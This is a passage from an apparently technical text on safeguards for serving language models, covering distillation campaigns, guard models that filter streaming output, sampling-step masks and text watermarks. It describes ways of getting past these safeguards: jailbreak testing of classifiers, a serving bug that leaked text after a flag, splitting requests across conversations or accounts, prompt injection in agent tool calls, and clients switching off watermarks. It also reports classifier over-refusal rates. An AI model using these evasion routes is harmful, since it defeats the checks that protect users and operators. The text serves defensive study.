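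vLLM does cap the number of parallel completions in a single request, and rejects anything above the cap before it reaches the engine. The default is 16,384. At the 1,900 tokens a second that a well-filled OPT-13B server produces, that many answers of 300 tokens each would take about 43 minutes. For public servers, vLLM suggests a cap such as 64 or 128. With 64, the same calculation gives 10 seconds.

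### Fair scheduling inside the engine

Fixed rate limits waste capacity when a server is quiet. If Ben is the only user at three in the morning, there is no reason to hold him to two requests a minute. Fixed limits also don't prevent queues at busy times. vLLM's scheduler normally handles requests in order of arrival or priority, so if Ben and his friends submit 50 long requests just before Ana submits her question, it may wait behind all of them.

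Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, proposed a scheduler called the Virtual Token Counter. The engine keeps a running total for each customer,

c = w_p × (prompt tokens) + w_q × (output tokens),

with a higher weight on output because decode uses the processor less efficiently. Whenever the batch has room, the engine admits the next request from whichever waiting customer has the lowest total. With weights of 1 and 2, Ana's question adds 200 + 2 × 100 = 400 to her total, and Ben's request adds 28,000 + 2 × 32,000 = 92,000 to his. If both always have requests waiting, Ana gets about 230 answers for each request of Ben's.

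A customer who came back after a week away would have a very low total and could monopolise the server until it caught up. The engine therefore raises a returning customer's total to at least the lowest total among those already waiting. Sheng and colleagues proved that while two customers both keep requests waiting, the weighted service they receive never differs by more than

2 × max(w_p × P, w_q × M),

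where P is the longest prompt and M is the number of tokens that fit into the batch. For a 12 GB cache at 0.1 MB per token, M is about 117,000 and the bound is about 470,000. That is roughly five of Ben's requests, however long the two of them keep going.

The counter does not account for prefix caching, so the scheduler may switch to a different customer just when the current customer's next request could have reused cached blocks. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (Cao et al., 2025) gives each customer an allowance that the scheduler tops up in rounds. Among customers with some allowance left, the scheduler picks the request with the longest prefix already in the cache. The amount of service customers receive can differ more in the short run, but the engine repeats less work.

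Fair scheduling is a weak defence against misuse because it shares out the engine's capacity without refusing anyone. It also divides that capacity by account, so on a busy server with three other customers who have one account each, someone who opens seven accounts gets 70 per cent of it.

### Patterns that appear only across accounts

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid outsiders from distilling theirs. They argue on safety grounds that the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards, though they also have an obvious commercial interest. Large-scale copying requires many answers, and copiers spread their requests over accounts that each look unremarkable on their own.

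*OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes one such campaign against OpenAI. On 24 and 25 July 2026, the company saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. That is an average of four prompts per user over two days, too few for any workable rate limit to catch. By 28 July, when OpenAI shut the campaign down, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. They were trying to extract the model's reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from its answers. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, they did this by sending requests that passed authentication through the ordinary service, without breaking into any database.

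OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts to Moonshot AI but, as Johnson noted, published no technical evidence for the link. Logs can provide good evidence that accounts are working together without showing who is behind them. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, treats investigating coordinated campaigns and protecting individual requests as separate defences.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that operators affiliated with Alibaba ran the largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured, using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to hold over 151 million exchanges with Claude from May to July. At the peak, they held nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds. A legitimate developer whose coding agent makes dozens of model calls per task could reach that rate. But the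 operators' software added the same fixed instruction to every request. Thousands of accounts that all send the same instruction are very probably working together, even though any curious developer might send it once.

Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, but the traffic quickly moved to a second. The company now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. At Alibaba's peak, a cut in that range would leave between 30,000 and 300,000 exchanges a day.

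A single provider's logs may also hold only part of a campaign. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory about Chinese AI companies that spread their requests over several AI providers, cloud platforms and resellers to avoid detection at any one of them. Some resellers automatically obscure information about the user. Providers can partly make up for this by sharing their findings, and OpenAI shared what it learned in July with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

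Comparing accounts also produces false alarms. If Ana's lecturer sets an exercise with a prepared prompt, 300 students may send the same text from the same campus network in one evening. It is impossible to tell them from a small distillation campaign by the text alone. Better evidence includes the age of the accounts, how their owners pay and what else they use the model for.

Operators can spot a stolen key by comparing its current use with its past use. Anthropic described criminals who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Each request carried a valid key. But if a key has been used for a year to summarise invoices during office hours and is then used to probe other companies' networks at night, the change is obvious to anyone who reads the log. A daily quota would have limited how much the thieves could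 do before someone noticed.

### Abuse review and privacy

To find a shared instruction, the provider has to store prompts or fingerprints of them, and many customers don't want that. Customers such as hospitals and law firms may ask for zero data retention, a contract under which the provider doesn't keep prompts and answers after it has responded. The provider can still run automatic filters while it handles the request and keep the times and token counts it needs for billing, but it can't go back later and read an account's prompts and answers.

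According to Anthropic, one way researchers linked to "state actors of concern" get around its controls is by abusing zero-retention arrangements. It argues that providers cannot safely offer advanced biology capabilities without retaining some data.

The same report from Anthropic also gives customers good reason to worry. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot silently passed some of its customers' requests to Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, including almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. In those requests, Anthropic's investigators found working login details for major Chinese companies, and data from a camera archive that one user was analysing to follow a single person's movements. These users believed they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi, but abuse review had exposed their data to a company they had never dealt with.

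As a compromise, an operator can store a hash of each prompt and delete the text. Reviewers can still find identical prompts across accounts, but changing one word defeats the comparison. Another option is to keep the text for a fixed period, which gives reviewers much more information. OpenAI shut down the July campaign about four weeks after the first sign of it, and the stolen key was in use for three weeks, so a retention period of a few days would have lost most of the evidence in both cases.

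An organisation that runs its own server decides for itself whether to keep a record of prompts, and has to set one up if it wants one. In llama.cpp's server, the option that saves prompts to a directory is off by default, and Debian describes it as only for debugging.

### Access tiers for verified users

A gateway can give verified users permissions that it denies to everyone else. It looks up the tier attached to the caller's key, and the tier determines which models the caller may use, how strict the content filters are and how large the quota is. This requires the provider to verify its customers' identities.

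The case for tiers is strongest when it is impossible to tell from the text of a request whether it is dangerous. Anthropic described a researcher who used Claude to catalogue animal venoms and design new compounds from them. The stated aim was painkillers, but the same work could produce paralysing agents. A filter strict enough to stop a weapons programme would also stop a drug company. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

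The evidence that restricting access works is encouraging but thin. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the public. But it may have missed some, and copiers had other strong models to target. People shut out of a provider's best models may also turn to weaker ones. A researcher working on a dangerous form of bird flu used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because filters on the stronger models blocked such work. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help, so the restriction was still of some use.

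Identity checks also exclude some people who have done nothing wrong but live in an unsupported country or have good reason to stay anonymous. Anthropic can demand identification when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts whose holders don't provide it. A check at sign-up is weak evidence of who uses the account a month later.

### When an account is not a person

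Quotas, fair scheduling and bans all treat an account as if it stood for one person or organisation. For someone who can open many accounts, a quota mainly determines how many they need. If Anthropic had limited each account to 100 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts to sustain its peak rate, each with an email address, a means of payment and an internet connection that didn't look suspicious. Setting these up would have taken money and work, but it seems feasible. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had already counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. An honest user of a coding agent would have reached the same daily limit within a morning.

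Many people can also share one account. Anthropic investigated an account that a reseller was using as a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer spent about an hour on a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. In such an account, a sudden change of subject may only mean that a different customer is using it, and banning the account cuts off all of them.

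On a rented GPU with a single anonymous user, there are no accounts to compare. The user is also the operator, so they hold the API key, set the limits and can delete the logs. The cloud company knows who pays and how busy the processor is, but normally not what the prompts contain. On the user's own laptop, there is no bill either, though an API key can still keep out other people on the same network.

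## Filtering prompts and responses as text

A ban only stops someone the operator has already caught. To block a harmful answer the first time someone asks for it, the operator has to check the text itself. An input filter checks the prompt, and an output filter checks the model's answer. The keyword filter for "sarin" could check both, but crudely. A guard model, usually a small language model, can often name the type of harm as well as flag it. Unlike a word list, it has some chance of distinguishing a question about the Tokyo attack from a request for a sarin recipe.

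### Where the filters run

Suppose the university adds a guard model to its chat service. As with the keyword filter, the gateway is the natural place to check prompts. If the gateway finishes the check before forwarding the prompt, Ana has to wait for the guard model and then the main model. The gateway can avoid this delay by forwarding the prompt immediately and holding back the answer until the check finishes. If the check takes 0.2 seconds and prefill takes 0.5, Ana notices no delay, and the only drawback is some wasted prefill on prompts that the guard model rejects.

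An output filter can also run in the gateway, but the API server is a slightly better place for it. The API server already handles the answer as text and can abort a request directly, whereas a gateway has to close the connection and rely on the runtime to detect the disconnection. The engine is a poor place for prompt or response filters because it works with token IDs, and any pause there slows every request in the batch. A guard model needs an engine too, but it normally runs on its own, either on a separate GPU or in a reserved part of the main model's GPU.

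Evidence from Anthropic's first system of this kind favours filtering both prompts and responses, although an input filter is simpler because the whole prompt is there to read. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) paid outsiders to try to extract answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On a sample of these testers' prompts, about 14 per cent of attempts succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training. An input classifier cut that to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier cut it further, to 0.5 per cent.

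### Holding text back or letting it out

An output filter has to cope with streaming. Say the university's model produces 50 tokens a second for Ana, and the guard model checks her answer every 20 tokens, taking 0.2 seconds each time. The first 20 tokens take 0.4 seconds to generate, so the first verdict arrives after 0.6 seconds. If the API server releases text at once, Ana has received 30 tokens by then. If it holds text back, she looks at an empty screen for 0.6 seconds. With n tokens per check, a speed of v tokens a second and a checking time of c seconds,

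tokens released before the verdict = n + v × c

delay before the first text = n / v + c.

These are the same quantity, measured in tokens and in seconds. The operator can choose between letting users see unchecked text and delaying the output, but can reduce the exposure or the delay only with a faster guard model or more frequent checks.

The table applies the same figures to an answer of 300 tokens.

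| Method | First text after | Whole answer after | Tokens shown unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.02 s | 6 s | 300 |
| Hold the whole answer, check once | 6.2 s | 6.2 s | 0 |
| Pause the model during each check | 0.6 s | 9 s | 0 |
| Hold each piece, check while the model continues | 0.6 s | 6.2 s | 0 |
| Release at once, check in parallel | 0.02 s | 6 s | up to 30 at a time |

Holding each piece of text for checking while the model generates the next looks like the best compromise. The first piece appears after 0.6 seconds, and the rest follow at normal speed because the guard model checks each piece in 0.2 seconds, less than the 0.4 seconds it takes to generate one. If the check took 0.5 seconds, each piece would fall another 0.1 seconds behind.

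Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *SentGuard* when they replayed real answers at different speeds. Their guard model checks the text at the end of each sentence or clause, and each check takes 36 milliseconds. For an average answer of 160 tokens in 16 pieces, pausing generation for every check added 576 milliseconds. When the checks ran while the model kept generating, only the last check added time, so the delay was 36 milliseconds at any speed up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the guard model could not quite keep up, and the delay rose to about 100 milliseconds.

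Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, offers customers both kinds of streaming. Microsoft says its service runs every prompt and answer through several classification models. The main ones cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and each category is graded "safe", low, medium or high. By default, the service buffers the answer and returns it in chunks after filtering. In asynchronous mode, it sends the text immediately, and the filter's results follow in steps of up to about 1,000 characters, which is roughly 250 tokens, or five seconds of text at Ana's speed.

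When Microsoft (2023) introduced the asynchronous mode, it warned that users might receive harmful passages that the default mode would have caught immediately. It therefore limited the mode to approved customers with uses such as summarisation or writing code. Now any customer can turn it on in the settings. These customers are the companies that build applications on the service, so the people who read the text cannot choose whether it is checked first.

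### Judging an unfinished answer

Harmful answers are harder to detect before they are complete, because they often begin like safe ones. A guard model trained on complete answers can also make serious errors on partial ones. Yu and colleagues tested WildGuard, an open guard model trained this way, on their own collection of conversations. On complete answers, it reached an F1 score of 95.4 out of 100. F1 combines the share of harmful texts a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. When WildGuard judged answers sentence by sentence, it flagged 45 per cent of the safe ones at some point.

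Every additional check can produce another error. If a guard model raised a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of checks, and the checks were independent, it would interrupt 1 − 0.995^16, or 7.7 per cent, of safe answers checked in 16 pieces. In practice the checks overlap, so the errors add up more slowly.

The remedy is to train the guard model on partial answers, which requires deciding how to label them. Sharma and colleagues gave each partial answer the label of the complete one, so their output classifier learned to predict, at each token, whether the complete answer would be harmful. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) object in *Predict, Don't React* that this method labels openings like "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever they begin a harmful answer.

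Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is instead trained to find the point at which an answer becomes unsafe. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) located that point in the training data by cutting off each harmful answer after every token and having several models continue it. A token counted as the turning point if at least 85 per cent of the continuations were unsafe or borderline, and if a much larger model also classified the text so far as unsafe. They added the second condition because some models drift into harmful text whatever the opening.

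The guard model comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It reads the conversation alongside the main model and has two small classifiers on its last layer, one for the user's prompt and one for the answer. The answer classifier labels each new token safe, controversial or unsafe. The guard model doesn't reread earlier tokens, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the answer. It raises an alarm only after two bad labels in a row, to avoid stopping an answer because of one odd token.

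Zhao and colleagues also trained a version that reads complete answers, and the streaming version scored only about two points lower on average. In 86 per cent of 813 harmful answers, the streaming version first flagged harm in the same sentence where human annotators had marked its start. It did worse on the long, untidy reasoning that some models write before they answer, where it caught the harm within 128 tokens in about two thirds of cases.

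Kavumba and colleagues published their own guard model, StreamGuard, in April 2026. It forecasts harm that has not yet appeared. For each partial answer in its training data, they had four models write four continuations each, scored all 16 for harm with a version of Qwen3Guard, and took the average,

v = (1/16) × (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_16),

where each score s lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an answer has just announced the first step in building a bomb, without yet naming it. Nothing harmful is on the page, so a guard model that looks for the turning point may still call it safe. If 12 of the 16 continuations score 1 and the rest 0, StreamGuard learns to give it 0.75.

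On the 813 harmful answers in Qwen's test, the eight-billion-parameter StreamGuard missed about 40, while Qwen3Guard-Stream of the same size missed about 64. StreamGuard flagged the answer by the end of the marked sentence in 92.6 per cent of cases, compared with 89.9 per cent for Qwen3Guard-Stream. On safe answers that resemble harmful ones, both had false-alarm rates of around 4.5 per cent, but at the middle size StreamGuard's rate was higher than Qwen3Guard-Stream's (6.0 against 4.9 per cent).

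These results provide little evidence about answers that turn harmful late, because the marked sentence was the first one in 91 per cent of the test answers. StreamGuard was also trained on Qwen3Guard's scores, so it probably shares some of that model's errors. Still, forecasting seems the better approach for dangerous instructions, because a filter that responds only once the harmful sentence appears may be too late.

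Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard, a guard model that checks an answer at the end of each sentence, because they reasoned that single tokens carry too little meaning. On WildGuardTest, a public collection of test conversations, it detected 89 per cent of harmful answers within two sentences. Qwen3Guard-Stream detected 53 per cent, with a similar rate of false alarms. Across five such collections, however, SentGuard interrupted an average of 7.4 per cent of safe answers. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, which contains far less borderline material, but no public chat service could tolerate a rate close to 7.4 per cent.

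### Learning only what is safe

All these guard models learn from examples of harm, so they may miss kinds of harm that their training data lacks. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that instead learns from about 40,000 ordinary chatbot requests, none of them harmful, and flags anything too unlike them.

The filter compares texts using three embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It treats each list as a point in space and measures how closely the points of known safe texts surround those of a new text. It then estimates how unusual those measurements would be for a safe text.

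vLLM runs the model in worker processes, and the main process, which receives their output, is idle most of the time. Ganguly and colleagues put their filter there, and it checks each answer every 20 tokens while the workers keep generating. The filter groups texts from up to 32 requests and runs its embedding models on the same GPU as the main model. On an NVIDIA H200, it slowed vLLM by 1.5 per cent in a test with 500 prompts and by 6 per cent with 5,000. An operator can therefore check answers as they appear without a second server, at least if the GPU has spare memory.

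On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social-media posts, Ganguly and colleagues' filter wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of safe texts when set to catch 95 per cent of the harmful ones. Every other tool they tested flagged more than half. But the safe texts were requests to chatbots, so the filter may have been partly distinguishing social-media posts from requests. On BeaverTails, where the harmful texts come from conversations with a chatbot, it flagged 78 to 88 per cent of the safe texts at the same setting. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when safe and harmful texts are very similar, and suggest adding a second filter that reasons about intent.

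### After the alarm

When a filter raises an alarm, the simplest option is for the API server to stop sending text and abort the request, which also frees memory for other users. In tests by Yu and colleagues, stopping at the first alarm saved between 64 and 451 tokens per harmful answer, depending on the dataset.

An output classifier can stop a response only if the software sending the text acts on the classifier's flag. During Anthropic's tests, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Sharma and colleagues traced the success to a mistake in the serving software. The classifier had correctly flagged the output, but the software went on to send up to 128 more tokens, which is more than two and a half seconds of text at 50 tokens a second.

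If the text has already gone out, the operator can try to withdraw it. The server sends a notice, and the application removes the answer from the screen, provided its developer has written code to handle the notice. By then Ana may have copied the text, or a coding agent may have run the command, and withdrawal can't undo either. It is therefore better suited to an insulting joke than to instructions for a weapon.

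A system that holds text back can also make the model try again. Zhao and colleagues combined Qwen3Guard-Stream with CARE, an existing method that keeps the latest 40 tokens in a buffer. After an alarm, CARE discards the unsafe text and steers the model towards a safer continuation, up to five times. With a small Qwen model, the share of answers that a larger model judged safe rose from 47.5 to 85.7 per cent, and the quality of the answers also improved. Users waited an average of 70 extra tokens, or 1.4 seconds at Ana's speed. About nine tenths of the test prompts were harmful, so ordinary users would wait much less. One answer in seven was still unsafe, so an operator would need another safeguard for those.

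Finally, the gateway can route the conversation to a different model, perhaps one with stricter rules or less knowledge of the dangerous subject. Users flagged by mistake still get an answer, so false alarms are less annoying. The second model has to process the whole conversation again because it can't reuse the first one's KV cache, whose keys and values depend on the first model's weights. Routing is easiest after an alarm from the input filter, because the user hasn't seen any of the answer yet. If the output filter raises the alarm, the user may see a partial answer replaced by another model's.

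### Should the filter be a separate model?

One advantage of a separate filter over training the main model to refuse more reliably is that the developer can update the filter alone. Anthropic generated the training data for its classifiers from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, which it calls a constitution. When a new danger appears, its staff can add to the list and retrain the classifiers. Retraining the main model could change how it behaves on everything else, which the staff would then have to test again.

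A guard model that reads only text also works with any main model. If the university replaces its Llama model with one from Qwen, it can keep StreamGuard as it is, but it would have to retrain a classifier that reads activations, because such a classifier works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. This matters most to operators of open-weight models, who may not have the money or skill to retrain a classifier.

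Operators who use a guard model adopt its developer's idea of what is harmful. Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, which it defines as deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures. A university in another country may not want a Chinese company to decide which statements about a government are false. Operators do have some choice, because they can treat texts labelled "controversial" as safe or unsafe. The strict setting, which treats them as unsafe, raised the score of the largest full-text version from 76 to 91.4 on one public collection of prompts and lowered it from 81.3 to 68.8 on another. The people who labelled the two collections evidently disagreed about what counts as harmful.

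The most practical objection to filtering is the extra computation. Anthropic's improved classifiers of 2025 added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to answer. StreamGuard and its rivals take 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for one user. But that is only 105 to 420 decisions a second, and the OPT-13B server produces about 1,900 tokens a second when it batches many requests. To check every token, the operator would have to batch the guard model's checks too, or run several copies of it.

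The usual way to reduce the overhead of filtering is to run a lightweight filter first and send only what it flags to a slower one. If the first filter adds 2 per cent overhead and flags a tenth of the traffic, and the second would add 23.7 per cent if it ran on everything, the average overhead is 2 + 0.1 × 23.7, or about 4.4 per cent. *PGuard* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which a classifier that reads activations screens everything and a separate guard model examines only what the classifier flags. The first filter can raise many false alarms because the second corrects them, but the second cannot catch anything the first misses.

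No one found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's prototype classifiers in more than 3,000 hours of attempts, but false alarms were a serious problem. The prototype would have refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. With an improved version, which covered chemical weapons, the model blocked more than 95 per cent of a large set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without classifiers. The improved classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

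Dangerous requests are rare, so even this small increase would consist mostly of mistaken refusals. On a service with a million conversations a day, it would mean 3,800 extra refusals. If 100 of the million were dangerous and the filter caught 95 of them, about 39 of every 40 extra refusals would be mistakes. The refusals would also be unevenly spread, since Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase for questions about chemistry. Later work has weakened this objection considerably. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported refusals on only 0.05 per cent of traffic with a system that also reads the model's activations.

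The objection that a filter can miss meaning spread over several texts is harder to answer. An answer may be unintelligible without its prompt, for example if the user has told the model to replace the names of chemicals with harmless words. Anthropic's first output classifier checked only the answer and was vulnerable to this, so its successor checks the prompt and answer together. The same remedy works for a plan spread over many turns of one chat, because each request includes the earlier messages, though long conversations take more compute to check.

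Filtering doesn't work if Ben asks four innocent-looking questions in separate conversations, because each answer passes the filter even if the university would have refused to provide them together. A review of his whole account might reveal the pattern, but usually only after he has received the answers.

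## Constraints and watermarks at the sampling step

A text filter can only check text the model has already produced. A measure at the sampling step acts earlier, after the model computes the logits and before the sampler chooses a token. It can make a particular token impossible or leave a hidden statistical trace in the choice. But it works with scores for the next token, which are poor evidence of whether the whole answer is harmful.

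### Changing the scores

The usual hook at the sampling step is a logits processor, a function that takes the scores for the next token, often together with the tokens so far, and returns altered scores. One of the simplest alterations is temperature, which divides every score by the same number. A mask is a more drastic alteration that sets the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, so their probability after softmax is exactly zero.

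Suppose Ana asks for a short story, and the model has written "The morning was cold and". To keep the arithmetic small, assume that only four tokens can follow: "grey" with a probability of 40 per cent, "overcast" with 30, "wet" with 20 and "windy" with 10. If a mask rules out "wet", the sampler divides the other probabilities by the 80 per cent that remain,

p'_i = p_i / (1 − p_banned),

which gives 50 per cent for "grey", 37.5 for "overcast" and 12.5 for "windy". "Grey" is still four times as likely as "windy". The model itself hasn't changed, and would give "wet" 20 per cent again as soon as the operator lifted the mask.

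### Grammars and tool calls

An assistant books rooms or edits files through tool calls, which are short structured messages that name a function and its arguments for another program to carry out. These messages must be in an exact format, usually JSON, a common notation for data. According to llama.cpp's *README.md*, the caller can enforce a format by supplying either a grammar, which is a set of rules for which strings are valid, or a JSON schema, which lists the permitted fields and values. At each step, the runtime works out which tokens could continue a valid string and masks the rest.

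Suppose the university's assistant can book study rooms, and the schema allows bookings of one to four hours. When the model fills in the number of hours, the mask leaves only the digits 1 to 4, so a booking for 400 hours is impossible. The schema can also limit the assistant to approved tools. If the schema lists only functions that read the timetable, the model can't produce a valid call that changes the timetable.

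These guarantees cover only the form of the output. The schema can't establish that Ana wanted the room. The assistant could also follow an instruction it found on a web page and book every room in the building, and each call would still be valid. The program that carries out the calls therefore still has to check permissions. Even the form isn't fully guaranteed, because an answer that reaches its length limit may stop in the middle of a JSON object.

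A grammar can also prevent the model from refusing. If the model assigns 90 per cent probability to the first token of a refusal and 10 per cent to an opening brace, and the grammar permits only the brace, the brace's probability becomes 100 per cent. An operator who relies on the model's refusals should therefore include a way to decline in the grammar, such as an error field.

In vLLM's current engine, clients can no longer choose a structured-output backend, the library that turns a schema into masks, for each request. vLLM offers more than one backend and falls back from one to another.

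### Bans on particular tokens

A token ban is a mask that stays the same throughout the answer. In llama.cpp, a request can raise or lower any token's score by attaching a bias to it, or ban the token by setting the bias to "false". Banning special tokens is useful, for instance, to stop a model from opening a tool call when no tools are available.

Token bans work badly for blocking words. The token for "Hello" with a space before it differs from the token for "Hello" without one, and a rarer word like "sarin" may consist of several tokens that also occur in harmless words. If a caller gives llama.cpp a phrase instead of a token, it applies the bias to every token in the phrase, so a ban on "Hello, World!" could remove commas from the whole answer. A more careful processor blocks the last token of a word only after the earlier ones have appeared. Even then, as with the keyword filter, the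 model can still discuss the subject in other words.

Callers can also ban tokens. One llama.cpp option bans the token that ends an answer, so the model keeps generating until it reaches some other limit. On a shared server, this is a good reason for the gateway to restrict which sampling settings a request may contain.

### A watermark in the random numbers

Masks restrict what the model can write, while a statistical watermark leaves a pattern in the text that someone with a secret key can detect later. The method in vLLM, Gumbel-max sampling, can leave this pattern without changing the token probabilities. It replaces the sampler's random numbers with numbers calculated from the key and the preceding tokens.

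For each possible token i, the runtime calculates a number u_i between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. It then picks the token with the highest value of

u_i^(1/p_i).

The table applies this rule to Ana's story.

| Token | Probability p | Keyed number u | u^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| wet | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| windy | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

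The runtime outputs "overcast". Elsewhere in the story the preceding tokens differ, so the keyed numbers differ too, and over many such choices the runtime still picks "grey" 40 per cent of the time. The rule preserves every token's probability exactly, as long as the keyed numbers behave like random ones.

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It recalculates u for each token that actually appears and adds up

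S = Σ_t −ln(1 − u_t).

In text written without the key, each term averages 1, so n tokens give a total of about n, with a standard deviation of √n. Watermarked text scores higher because the rule favours tokens with high values of u. The test statistic is

z = (S − n) / √n.

A z threshold of about 3.1 wrongly flags roughly one unmarked text in a thousand. Watermarked tokens as open as the one in Ana's story score about 2 on average, so 40 of them would give a z of 6.3. But most tokens in ordinary prose are nearly certain, and a token that is certain scores 1 on average with or without the watermark. If one token in ten is as open as Ana's and the rest are certain, a 300-token answer has an average z of only 1.7, and it takes about 960 tokens to reach 3.1.

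Another approach, the green list, does change the probabilities. PyPI's *vllm-sbw* add-on for vLLM implements it as a logits processor. At each position, the key selects a quarter of the vocabulary as "green", and the processor adds 2 to the logits of those tokens. The detector counts green tokens, which should make up about a quarter of unmarked text. If "wet" were the only green word among Ana's four, its probability would rise from 20 to 65 per cent. Alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, works by adjusting token probabilities. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) point out that watermarking alters them again. This safety concern is most obvious for green lists.

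The package also accepts settings with each request, so a client can turn the watermark off by setting the bias to zero. An operator who wants to watermark every answer has to strip that setting at the gateway. The operator also has to replace the package's default key, which anyone can read.

### Watermarking in vLLM

vLLM's own support dates from September 2026, when Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz (2026), in *Watermarking in vLLM*, described an implementation by engineers from Mistral and Red Hat. They wanted a watermark that leaves the model's output distribution intact, survives some editing, runs fast and needs little software to detect. The implementation uses Gumbel-max sampling, with dedicated GPU kernels to keep it fast.

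The extra computation is small. A Llama model with eight billion parameters has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Even if each keyed number took 100 operations, that would be 13 million operations per generated token, less than a thousandth of the 16 billion the model already needs. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a watermark from Meta's researchers that also builds on Gumbel-max, and reports no inference overhead. Batching adds no real difficulty. The numbers for Ana's answer depend on the key and her own preceding tokens, so a kernel can calculate them for every request in the batch in parallel.

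Speculative decoding is harder to watermark because the engine also makes random decisions when it accepts or rejects the draft model's proposals. The detector can't reproduce those decisions unless they come from the key. One solution is to choose the main model's token with the keyed numbers and accept the draft model's proposal only if it is the same token. In the earlier example, the main model gave "Paris" a probability of 78 per cent and "The" 22 per cent, while the draft model gave them 90 and 10. If the draft model's token is drawn independently, the two tokens match 0.78 × 0.90 + 0.22 × 0.10 ≈ 72 per cent of the time, whereas the ordinary rule accepts 88 per cent of proposals. If both models use the same keyed numbers, the tokens match 88 per cent of the time, though with more than two candidates the match rate can still be lower than the ordinary rule's acceptance rate.

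Earlier research had found a general trade-off in which a stronger watermark means fewer accepted proposals. He, Li and colleagues (2026) sought to reduce it in *Improve the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency*. vLLM's implementation, Meta's and a newer one from Mistral all support speculative decoding.

With one key, Gumbel-max sampling always gives the same answer to the same prompt, because the prompt always produces the same numbers. Ben's 16 alternative summaries would all be identical. A model that repeats a phrase may also get stuck in a loop, because the repeated words produce the same numbers again. vLLM includes safeguards for repeated contexts. Sander and colleagues restore variety with a second key, and Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, from December 2026, uses several hidden sets of keys. But more keys make detection harder. A detector that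 tried ten keys, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, would wrongly flag about 1 per cent of unmarked texts unless it used a stricter threshold.

Mistral reports that its detector finds 91 to 95 per cent of watermarked texts at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. If the university tested 10,000 essays that students had written entirely themselves, the detector would wrongly flag about ten.

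### What a watermark can prove

The Transformers library gained Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text as a logits processor in 2024, as described in Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text*. Claude's watermark is now also based on SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the method has a negligible effect on speed and uses no extra tokens. Google had tested it on part of its Gemini traffic and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

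Anthropic is fairly open about its watermark's limits. The watermark is sparse in factual passages and code, where often only one token is right, and a complete rewrite removes it. It contains no information about the user, so it can't help trace an abusive account. It also can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. If Ana wrote an essay in Spanish and had Claude translate it, the English version would carry the watermark throughout, because Claude chose every word. A negative result proves even less, since the text may be too short or come from another company's model.

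In August, Anthropic said that it would soon offer a detection service for Claude's watermark. Three months later, most people still couldn't test for it, according to *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026). One reason for caution is that anyone with the key could produce text that falsely appears to be Claude's, but a watermark that only its owner can check is of little use to a teacher or a newspaper.

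### The EU's duty to mark AI output

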